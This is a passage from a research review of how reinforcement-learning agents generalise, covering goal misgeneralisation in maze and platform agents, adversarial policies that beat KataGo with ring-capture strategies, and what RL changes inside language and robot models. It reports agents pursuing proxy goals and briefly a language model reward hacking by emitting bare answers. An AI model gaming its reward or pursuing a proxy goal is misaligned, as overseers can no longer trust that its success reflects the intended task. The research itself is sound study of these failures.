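This training most directly addresses habits, because no single route or sequence of turns works on every track. It also reduces uncertainty by showing the policy thousands of example tracks. Green and colleagues did not teach the policy to hedge, and adding memory lowered its score by 13%. They explain that the observations already contained nearly everything the policy needed.

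The version without a camera also avoided the problem with absolute coordinates, because it received the gates' positions relative to the drone and to each other. But the specialists had the same input and still failed, so relative positions are not enough when training covers only one track. Green and colleagues did not try training with absolute positions on varied tracks, which would show how much the choice of input contributed.

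The training used an ordinary PPO critic, with nothing specifically to prevent memorisation through bootstrapped targets. A small penalty on large weights, which generally discourages overfitting, improved the results.

Most of the test tracks came from the same program as the training tracks, so the 69.8% applies mainly to new tracks that resemble those used in training. Green and colleagues have not tested moving gates, new obstacles or very different types of track.

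## What has an agent learned when it competently pursues the wrong goal?

In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but earns little reward because it uses them to pursue the wrong goal. This can happen when pursuing a proxy goal, such as reaching the corner where the cheese usually is, earns almost as much reward in training as pursuing the intended goal.

Small agents in mazes and platform games reliably learn to pursue the wrong goal competently. Training them on enough levels where the wrong goal differs from the intended one usually prevents this. Researchers can predict fairly well which objects an agent will go for if they know which tasks it trained on. They disagree about whether such agents have goals or only respond to cues, such as a colour.

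### Losing a skill and misdirecting it

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues the wrong goal. They distinguish it from loss of capability, in which the agent no longer does anything useful. In slides on the same work, Langosco and colleagues illustrate loss of capability with an agent whose screen contrast has been changed.

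*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows that the same agent can lose its competence in one new situation and competently pursue the wrong goal in another. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in a 3D world in an order it didn't know, and it trained alongside a partner that visited them in the correct order. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they gave it a partner that used a wrong order, it skilfully followed that partner past every obstacle and collected one penalty after another, although its past reward was one of its inputs and it could have avoided the penalties by standing still.

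The reward in this example was correct, whereas the Crafter agent that walked into lava had learned a good policy for a flawed reward.

Langosco and colleagues count a policy as misgeneralising if it earns low reward and its path looks more like the pursuit of some goal than the output of fixed rules. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that they never formally define "low reward". Shah and colleagues also require the agent to be capable of the intended task, meaning that it could learn to do the task well with a little extra training. Neither definition requires the network to represent a goal internally.

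### Coins, cheese and keys

Langosco and colleagues trained PPO agents on modified Procgen games, usually on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. In CoinRun, the coin lay next to a wall at the right end of every training level. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged enemies and obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it often. In a follow-up experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may only reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent jumped against the right wall forever while the coin lay in view behind it. ACE, a method meant to correct the problem, raised the rate to 65.42%.

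To test whether the coin influenced their agent, Langosco and colleagues measured how often an agent would miss an invisible coin. Their agent missed the real coin less often, so the coin probably had some influence. They also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels made the agent go for the coin far more often, and larger shares helped further.

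In the maze game, the cheese was always in the top-right corner during training, and the agent later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. When the cheese could be anywhere in a small region around the corner during training, going to the corner no longer always led to it, but the agent still went there unless the region was quite large.

In the third game, the agent collects keys and is rewarded only for using them to open chests. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so every key was worth fetching. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only display the keys it already holds.

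### When the actor and the critic want different things

The CoinRun agent's actor and critic shared a network body. To find out what the critic responded to, Langosco and colleagues compared its values on 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin in view. Values were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. The 2020 study of CoinRun had found that coins usually raised the value, but in that study's levels coins and end walls always appeared together.

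The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall in 114 episodes, and each time it walked through and kept going right. In a typical episode, the critic's value peaked when the agent was just left of the wall, so an agent that followed its critic would have stopped there or come back.

So the actor had learned something like "move right" and the critic something like "reach the wall". Training never distinguished the two, because the episode ended at the coin beside the wall. The actor doesn't use the critic's output to choose actions, so the mismatch had no effect until the researchers changed the level. This makes it hard to infer an agent's goal from its value function, since the critic could learn the right goal even if the actor didn't.

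### Simple policies come first

Langosco and colleagues expected agents to learn proxies that are easier to detect than the intended goal, or that lead to reward more often. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) followed an agent through stages of learning. The agent moved on an open 11 × 11 grid, with the cheese in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and in a random cell in the rest.

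At first, the agent moved up or left with equal probability, regardless of where the cheese was. Later, it headed for the top-left region and passed through the cheese only if the cheese was on the way. In the last stage, it went straight to the cheese. At each change, the policy's regret (how far its return falls short of the best possible) dropped sharply, and its estimated complexity rose.

Elliott and colleagues had predicted this from a theory of an idealised Bayesian learner. After $n$ episodes, that learner favors the policy with the smallest value of

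$$nG + \lambda \ln n$$

where $G$ is the regret and $\lambda$ measures complexity. A simple policy with high regret can win early on, but the first term grows faster. The learner switches to the more complex policy when

$$\frac{n}{\ln n} = \frac{\Delta\lambda}{\Delta G}$$

Here $\Delta\lambda$ is the difference in complexity between the two policies, and $\Delta G$ is the difference in average regret. Suppose $\Delta\lambda$ is 30. If going to the corner adds 0.1 to average regret, the switch comes after about 2,300 episodes. If levels with the cheese elsewhere are ten times rarer, it adds only 0.01, and the switch takes about 31,000. Ordinary training doesn't work exactly like this learner, and the formal relation between them is an open problem, but the theory suggests why an agent can keep following a proxy for so long when levels that expose it are rare.

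### Choosing levels by regret

If rarity is the problem, an obvious remedy is to train more often on the levels where the proxy fails. The designer may not know which levels those are, or even what the proxy is. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, use regret to find them. For a policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$,

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

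An agent that always goes to the corner has no regret on levels where the cheese is there and high regret on levels where it isn't. A program that selects high-regret levels for training will therefore pick those with the cheese elsewhere, without any description of the proxy goal. Once the agent learns to go to the cheese, its regret on those levels falls and the program moves on to others.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that training can, in principle, produce a policy that pursues a proxy goal instead of the intended one. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and the two goals call for different behavior in 1% of training levels, a policy that pursues only the proxy loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best average return may therefore produce that policy. If it is then deployed in an environment where most levels distinguish the goals, it can lose nearly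 all of the achievable return.

Minimax regret training instead aims for the policy whose regret is smallest on the worst possible mix of levels. If the policy can observe which level it is in, some policy is optimal in every level and so has zero regret. A policy whose worst-case regret is within 0.01 of that optimum therefore loses at most 0.01 on any mix of levels, including levels that were rare in training.

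The researchers tested three small grid worlds. In the first, the cheese was usually in the corner. In the second, it usually lay on a dish, which served as the proxy. The third was a version of keys and chests. Ordinary training on randomly sampled levels needed about 10% distinguishing levels in the first and third tasks, and about 1% in the second. Since 2% was enough in CoinRun but not in two of these tasks, including a few distinguishing levels doesn't always work.

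They compared this with two methods that keep a store of high-regret levels. Prioritized level replay (PLR) can only replay levels it has already sampled, while ACCEL also makes small random edits to them. In most settings, both selected distinguishing levels far more often than random sampling did. With the cheese usually in the corner, every version worked when distinguishing levels had a 1% share. ACCEL with exact regret values worked in all three tasks at every nonzero share tested, down to 0.001%.

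Exact regret is rarely available, because calculating it requires knowing the best possible return in each level. A practical estimate is the highest return the agent has ever achieved in a level minus its current average return there. This estimate can be much too low if the agent has never done well in that level. Suppose a level has three chests, and an agent busy collecting keys has never opened more than one. If it now always opens one, its estimated regret is zero, although its true regret is two chests. In the keys task, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than random sampling. PLR, which was less flexible, was less affected by the estimation errors.

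The methods also need at least one level that separates the goals, because they work by amplifying such levels. When the training levels included none, ACCEL still succeeded if its edits could create one. Otherwise, the methods failed. All of this assumes that the reward is correct in the unusual levels, which a designer is least likely to have thought about.

### Colour, shape and chance

Sometimes the training levels fit several goals equally well. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line placed randomly in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. In 102 episodes, excluding those where it had to cross the line to reach the gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time. The agent seems to prefer colour over shape.

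Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents to find out why agents preferred a yellow gem to a red line. One problem was that shrinking the image for the agent made the line invisible about half the time, but the gem only about a fifth of the time. After they removed this difference and used a smaller maze, most of 100 agents still preferred the gem. But many chose the line when it was green.

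This seems to happen because the network receives an image as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is a combination of red and green. An agent can therefore learn to find a yellow line through either the red or the green channel. Agents that used the green channel would also go for a green line, which could be mistaken for a preference for shape. The channel an agent relied on depended on the random seed of its training run. In a test on black backgrounds, an agent's choice between a green and a red line accounted for 56% of the variation in its choice between the gem and the red line, so the channels explain much of the behavior but not all.

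### Preferences of 108 agents

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied such preferences more systematically. They used PPO to train agents to reach an object in random 8 × 8 mazes. The object was black, red or blue and had one of four shapes, which gives 12 goals. They trained a separate agent on each goal for 3 million steps. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained one copy on each of the eight red or black goals for another 3 million steps, which added 96 agents.

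In the tests, each maze contained two objects. With an extra colour and two extra shapes, there were 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Every agent played 100 episodes with each pair, and the researchers recorded which object it reached first, if any.

Nothing in training required the choices to be consistent, but they mostly were. Brown and Young gave each object a score $s$ for each agent, with the probability of choosing A over B equal to

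$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}$$

They fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs and tested them on the rest. The scores correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of cases, excluding near-ties. This figure covers 298 agents, including another 190 that had trained with a second, unrewarded object in some mazes.

Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. An agent trained on a red cross preferred crosses to red objects. There were exceptions, such as an agent trained on a red diamond that strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Overall, agents were most drawn to crosses and least drawn to black, the colour of the maze walls. Brown and Young attribute the influence of shape to a known bias of convolutional networks. But the agent that preferred the yellow gem also had a convolutional network, so how the objects appear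 in the image must matter too.

Agents kept preferences from earlier goals after training on new ones. An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still valued blue objects and diamonds. If the two goals shared a feature, training on the second strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and limited its preference for the new one. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued red more than before, but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did. Reversing the order could therefore change the final preferences considerably when the goals shared a feature, but had no strong effect when they shared nothing.

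### The latent policy gradient model

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a model that simulates the training of a very small agent in place of the real one, which has 4.8 million weights. The small agent has ten variables, $w$, the same number as there are colours and shapes. A list $\phi$ of zeros and ones describes each object, and its value is

$$v(\phi) = \phi \cdot Sw$$

The matrix $S$ sets how quickly the agent comes to value each feature and how far training on one feature affects the value of others. The simulated agent reaches a lone goal with probability $p = e^v/(1+e^v)$. In each stage of training, the model takes 100 small steps that increase

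$$J = p + \tau\,h(p)$$

where $h$ is the entropy of $p$ and $\tau$ sets how far the agent stays from perfect success. The values of $w$ at the end of one stage are the starting point for the next. To predict a test, the model turns the values of the two objects, and a value of 0 for reaching neither, into probabilities.

Without a second object in training, the gradient is

$$\nabla J = (1-\tau v)\,p\,(1-p)\,S^\top\phi$$

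so learning stops when the goal's value reaches $1/\tau$. The fitted $\tau$ is 0.698, which gives a value of 1.43 and a success probability of 81%. If the goal already has value $v$ when a stage begins, only the shortfall $1/\tau - v$ remains to be learned. The value of any other object $\phi'$ then changes by

$$\Delta v(\phi') = \Big(\frac{1}{\tau} - v\Big)\,\frac{\phi'^\top SS^\top \phi}{\phi^\top SS^\top \phi}$$

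The fitted strengths on the diagonal of $SS^\top$ are about 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamond and 8.9 for cross. If we ignore the links between features and start from zero, the model gives the following values.

| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0 |
| Red cross | 0.48 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.02 | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.02 | 0.41 | 0.95 |

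After training on the red diamond, the agent already values a red cross at 0.81 because it is red. Only 0.63 is left to learn, and part of that goes to red, so the cross itself ends up at 0.41 instead of 0.95. The model therefore reproduces how the diamond persists, how red strengthens and how training order matters. Models of animal conditioning partly inspired this model and make similar predictions about a new signal that appears alongside a familiar one.

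The full model has 57 fitted numbers, shared by all 298 agents. Brown and Young measured its error as the KL divergence between predicted and observed choices. They tested the model on training sequences left out of the fitting. They also fitted it only to agents with one stage of training and tested it on agents with two.

| Model | Held-out sequences | Fitted on one stage, tested on two |
|---|---|---|
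| Full model | 0.153 | 0.185 |
| Ignores the order of the stages | 0.155 | 0.202 |
| No links between features | 0.179 | 0.207 |
| Uses only the last stage | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |

The model's most impressive result is predicting the behavior of agents trained in two stages after fitting only on agents trained in one, since it had no examples of how a second stage changes an agent. It also did well on agents trained with a second object after fitting only on agents trained without one, with an error of 0.154. Including the whole training history improves the predictions a lot, but the order of that history adds little on average, even though it has clear effects for particular pairs of goals. On the data used for fitting, the model correctly predicted the preferred object in 87.7% of cases, or 79.0% after removing the outcome of reaching neither.

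Each training sequence had only one random seed. Brown and Young argue that the many related sequences partly make up for this. Their argument is reasonable for the overall patterns, but the colour-channel experiments suggest that a second agent with the same training could have different preferences. In one of them, only one of 512 agents strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. The new study also covers just one network design, one algorithm and one kind of maze.

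### A goal, or cues that direct a skill?

Brown and Young describe their agents as having values. Their results also fit a more modest account, in which the agent has a general skill at finding its way through a maze and certain cues direct that skill. If each colour and shape adds some attraction, the choices will be consistent, which is almost exactly what the model assumes. But an agent's choices fit better when each object gets its own value (an error of 0.092) than when values are sums over features (0.125 at best), so some combinations of features evidently matter beyond what each feature adds.

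Langosco and colleagues tried to distinguish pursuing a goal from following fixed rules by calculating how probable a path is for an agent heading to some square and for a "device" that reacts only to the type of cell in front of it. They calculated a 0.9999 probability that paths to a fixed but wrong square were goal-directed, and a 0.07 probability for paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route. But the researchers generated these paths with a script. A real network receives the whole maze, so it could react to a distant patch of yellow, which the device can't do. The calculation therefore doesn't rule out that a network is responding to cues rather than pursuing a goal.

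Several observations favour the cue account. Ramanauskas and Şimşek traced an agent's apparent preference for gems largely to a colour channel. The key-collecting agent moved toward pictures of keys it already had, which it would have little reason to do if its goal were to own keys. Marton and colleagues' decision tree reached its goal by following a wall and had no rule for recognising the goal.

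Still, these agents reach their proxies in mazes they have never encountered, which no fixed sequence of moves could do. Mini and colleagues could also redirect their maze agent by editing the channels that track the cheese, so that network represents a target's location in a form that can guide many different routes. The maze agents most likely use crude cues to select a target and a flexible skill to reach it. We may not need to assume even a target to explain the behavior of the CoinRun actor, which ran on through the wall.

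A sharper test would keep the cue but change its consequences. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) treats adapting to new circumstances, and probably choosing actions by their consequences, as core features of a goal-directed policy. For example, researchers could make the familiar keys useless and let the agent learn that a new object opens chests. An agent whose goal was to open chests should switch to the new object, while one that responded to keys should keep collecting them. The nearest existing case is the experiment in which the partner visited the spheres in the wrong order, and the agent didn't adapt. But its goal may have been to follow the partner, in which case it was right to continue.

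Failure to reach a target isn't conclusive either. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that an agent may act sensibly on a mistaken picture of its surroundings, so researchers need to examine its internal representations as well as its behavior.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that the question has an objective answer. In a maze without cheese, every policy is equally good at getting cheese, so wandering and searching look the same. If a mouse reaches the cheese, its goal may have been that piece, any cheese or any food. The same ambiguity arises even in a simple task from *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), whose behavioral measure they criticise. The task's goal region is four squares long, but the best policy always heads for the same part of it, so its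 behavior fits a narrower goal just as well.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that calling a system goal-directed tells us only how well a formal model fits it. Experiments can still rule out particular descriptions of its goal. For the CoinRun actor, moving the coin ruled out "get the coin", and the permeable wall ruled out "reach the wall". The results of both tests fit "move right", but they would also fit "get away from the start".

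## Do game players, language models and robots trained at scale show the same patterns?

Some of the same patterns appear in large systems. Go programs that beat every human misjudge unfamiliar positions much as small agents do, and researchers can read and edit features inside language models and robot models. But language models and many robot models first learn by imitating text or demonstrations, and many never learn a value function.

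| System | Value function in training | Value function when acting |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, a Go program | Yes, in the same network as the policy | Yes, it guides the search |
| Language model trained with PPO | Yes, a critic | No |
| Language model trained with GRPO | No | No |
| Robot model trained on demonstrations | No | No |

### A Go program that needs its value function

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, usually of 19 × 19 points, to surround territory. A player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, has one network with two outputs: a probability for each move, and the probability of winning from the current position. It searches by simulating promising moves and using the value output to judge the resulting positions. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits per move. Because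 the search relies on the value output, an error in that output can directly change KataGo's move, whereas an error in a PPO critic has no direct effect on actions after training.

KataGo learns by playing against itself. Its policy learns to imitate the result of the search, and its value output learns to predict who won. Bootstrapped targets are a suspected cause of weak generalisation in deep Q-networks, but they probably don't explain KataGo's errors, because its value output is trained on real results. KataGo's creator, David Wu, also explained in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* that the value output learns more slowly than the policy and from noisier data, because a game provides feedback on many moves but only one final result. Wu compensated by playing more games and taking fewer positions from each one to train the policy.

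KataGo's network estimates V, not Q. According to KataGo's website, a version released in April 2025 began recording data that could train an action-value output.

### Losing to a ring of stones

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program, the adversary, solely to beat the Go program KataGo. The adversary learned from games against a fixed copy of KataGo, and its search used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. The first version won by getting KataGo to end the game too early. After the researchers added a rule to prevent this, the adversary learned another strategy. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring.

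Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. When KataGo used ten million visits per move, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Yet human amateurs can beat the adversary. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without help from a computer.

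For most of each game it lost, KataGo's value output typically put its chance of winning above 99%. The estimate often dropped sharply only one move before the capture. Witty and colleagues' Amidar agent made the same kind of error in unfamiliar states. More search made KataGo harder to beat but did not remove the weakness, because the search evaluates positions with the same value output.

Wu says nobody is entirely sure why networks make this error, but thinks the network relies on rules of thumb that work for ordinary groups. A group is safe if it has two "eyes", empty points the opponent can't fill. Players often judge whether an eye is real by counting how many of the four diagonal points around it the opponent controls, and this shortcut can fail when a group forms a loop. Such groups are rare in self-play, so training seldom corrects the mistake. Suau and colleagues found similar habits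 in small mazes, where a cue was reliable only because of the agent's usual behavior.

Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's activations on two positions that differed by a single stone, which decided whether the ring was closed. The activations were similar in layer 25, but a few channels differed strongly in layer 26. Retraining KataGo on ring positions changed those channels in a similar way. This links the channels to the weakness, though researchers would have to edit the channels to show that they cause it.

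*Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* provides causal evidence for a different skill, reading ladders, in another program, Leela Zero. In a ladder, one player chases a group in a zigzag across the board, and a distant stone can decide the outcome. The study identified a very small set of components responsible for how the network evaluates ladders. It also found channels that keep a readable meaning from layer to layer, somewhat like the path channels in the Sokoban network. However, information about the value of the board appeared in checkerboard patterns, which a researcher looking for a map of strong and weak areas could easily miss.

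### Retraining and new architectures

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from ring positions. The original adversary soon stopped winning, and it won none of 50 games against a May 2023 network at only 32 visits. But after further training against the new networks, the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later networks and two other defences. The first alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. The second replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board within a single layer. Each row of the table shows the result against an adversary trained further to beat that defence.

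| Defence | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo retrained on ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo retrained on more ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows don't form a ranking, because the adversaries had different amounts of training. All of these attacks used rings of varying shapes. After nine rounds, KataGo beat every earlier adversary but still lost to new variants that humans find no harder to handle. One new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, so the defence made attacks harder.

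Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that doesn't use a ring. KataGo needlessly gives up two stones as if it could recapture, but the rule against repeating a board position forbids the recapture. This attack beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games at 512 visits, even though the network's input marks the moves this rule forbids.

The vision transformer's failure is informative because Wu had suggested that convolutional networks learn a local method of judging groups that doesn't extend to large ones. Networks that alternate convolutional and transformer blocks did better in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024). On positions from 24 games played by the original adversary, the probability of a successful attack fell from 70.44% to 23.91%. Accuracy at recognising ladders rose from 59.15% to 80.01%. But these networks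 learned from a million human games instead of self-play, and they were tested on old games, not against a new adversary that could look for weaknesses in the new design.

In the undated Go Magic interview, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of positions it used to misjudge, but that the underlying problem remains unsolved. The program has changed again since Tseng and colleagues tested it. *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026), KataGo's release notes from May, announces experimental support for training transformers. AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports in *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* that KataGo has released transformer networks and that they misread complicated fights less often. Nobody appears to have published a test of these networks against a newly trained adversary.

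### Language models with and without a critic

For a language model, the state is the text so far and an action is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The reward usually comes at the end, for instance 1 if the answer to a maths problem is correct and 0 if it isn't. PPO trains a critic to estimate the expected reward after each token, so that the algorithm can assign different amounts of credit to different parts of an answer.

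Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does without the critic. It samples several answers to the same question and compares their rewards $r_1, \dots, r_n$:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}$$

If two of eight answers are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Every token of a correct answer then has an advantage of 1.73, and every token of a wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. The mean estimates V only for the question, not for the partial answers that follow it. GRPO doesn't identify which step of a wrong answer was the mistake, and if all eight answers get the same reward, the advantages are all zero and the model learns nothing from them.

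Removing a poor critic does little harm. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, found that PPO's critics were barely better than chance at comparing alternative next steps in a solution. They replaced the critic with estimates from sampled continuations. If six of nine continuations of a half-finished solution reach the right answer, its value is about 0.67. On two sets of maths problems, this method outperformed PPO with up to nine times fewer updates. The result agrees with the small-agent studies in which an agent performed well despite an unreliable critic.

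Later work suggests that better training can make a critic useful. *VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) addressed several problems with critics, including bias and widely varying answer lengths. It scored 60.4 on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, more than ten points above the critic-free method it was compared with. VAPO also changed other parts of training, so the critic may not account for the whole lead.

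### Value errors without a value function

A language model can also compute something like a value error without being trained as a critic. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 70B simple reinforcement learning tasks in its prompt. The model improved by using the record of earlier choices and rewards, while its weights stayed fixed.

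The researchers analysed the language model's activations with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features closely matched the errors that temporal-difference learning uses to correct its estimates. Editing these features affected how the model computed errors and Q-values. The model had been trained only to predict text, so a network can develop this computation without a value loss. But the tasks supplied explicit rewards, and the result doesn't show that a model estimates the value of its own half-written answers.

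### What reinforcement learning changes in a language model

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on maths with GRPO for 600 steps. To track its features during training, they then trained one sparse autoencoder on the combined activations from 13 stages, so that each feature meant the same thing throughout.

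Only about ten features changed substantially, and the changes were largest near the output. Features that responded to arithmetic symbols, the marks around formulas and the boundaries between steps became more active, while features for the things and units in a problem became less active. About 86% of the total increase in feature activity came in the first 50 steps.

The reward explains much of this, because it required both a correct answer and a particular format. The researchers therefore also scored answers without regard to format. They then added to the original model's activations the directions of the features that training had strengthened.

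| Model | Correct and wrapped | Correct in any format | Wrapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| After training | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |
| Before training, with features added | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |

Short training mostly taught the model to present answers it could already find. The edited model did about as well as the trained one, with differences within the margin of error. In a separate test, the researchers took 29 problems that a related model got wrong before training and right afterwards. When they sampled 64 answers from the untrained model, it solved all 29 problems at least once.

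After 2,000 more training steps, the model's maths had improved, with accuracy in any format at 40.8%, compared with 30.0% for the original model. The model learned the format first and reasoning later, much as Elliott and colleagues' cheese-seeking agent learned simple policies before complex ones. But its features changed gradually, whereas the agent moved between distinct stages.

Du and colleagues also found a set of features involved in arithmetic. Removing them from a trained model lowered its accuracy on school maths problems from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing a set of formatting features had little effect. But activating the arithmetic features in the original model raised its accuracy by only about 6 of the 34 percentage points that training had added in that comparison, which suggests that a feature can be necessary for a skill without being enough to produce it. The "cheese vector"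 in the maze network had a similar one-sided effect.

One heavily trained model's responses to the training problems shrank from 205 tokens to 9, leaving just a wrapped answer, but still earned high reward. Its responses to other problems were of normal length. Du and colleagues call this reward hacking. The model may have memorised the answers, as game-playing agents memorise levels, but the change in length doesn't establish that.

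These results describe a much narrower change than a maze or Atari agent undergoes, because those agents start with random weights and must learn everything from reward. The results also come from small models. In models with 3 and 7 billion weights, the same kinds of formatting features became stronger, but tests of whether features caused the behavior were inconclusive.

### Steering a robot with words it no longer says

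A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Developers usually start with a model trained on images and text, then train it to imitate recorded demonstrations. This training gives the robot a policy but no value function.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts inside two such models, OpenVLA and π0. Each unit in certain layers adds a fixed vector $w_i$, multiplied by the unit's activation $f_i$, to the network's activations. They checked which words each vector made more likely. Units with a recognisable theme, such as "slow" or "up", were about as common after robot training as before, although the finished model outputs only movements. Further training for a particular robot mainly changed how the units favoured different movements and had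 little effect on words. As in the maths model, later training preserved much of what the network had already learned.

To steer the robot, the researchers chose a set $S$ of units with a common theme and fixed their activations at a constant $\alpha$:

$$\text{output} = \sum_{i \in S} \alpha\, w_i + \sum_{i \notin S} f_i\, w_i$$

Häon and colleagues tested OpenVLA on ten simulated tasks, such as putting objects into containers. The arm moved 27.73% farther on average with "fast" units active than with "slow" units active, though the effect ranged from almost nothing to 148.54%. For "up" units, editing the late layers moved the arm almost as far as editing all layers, while editing the early layers had very little effect. They also report steering a physical robot arm.

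This extends the maze and Sokoban interventions to networks with billions of weights, but changing an arm's speed is simpler than changing its destination or plan. The distances also don't show whether the robot did its task better.

### Adding a value function to a robot

Developers can add a value function when they want a robot to improve on its demonstrations. Physical Intelligence did this in 2025 for its model $\pi^*_{0.6}$, using a separate network to estimate how far the robot is from completing its task. The company uses these estimates to label recorded actions as better or worse than expected, and the policy learns with the label as an extra input. When the robot is performing a task, the company sets the label to "better". On some of the hardest tasks, such as making espresso, the method more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate.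 Because the policy learns from these labels, an error in the value estimates can teach the robot to prefer a worse action.

Robot policies that have no critic also contain value-like information. In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) trained a small detector to predict from a policy's internal features whether the robot would fail, and it worked on tasks outside its training data. As with the value information in Garcin and colleagues' Procgen actors, this information may be a by-product of recognising the situation, and the result doesn't show that the policy uses it to choose actions.

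A language model trained with GRPO would allow a cleaner test, since no critic influences its training data or its weights. Researchers could probe its activations for an estimate of the chance that a half-finished answer will be correct, then edit that estimate to see whether the model changes its approach. Du and colleagues tracked formatting and arithmetic but did not look for value. It also appears that no one has measured policy churn at large scale, as researchers have in Atari. This would require checking how often one update changes a language model's or robot's preferred action in situations outside the training batch.
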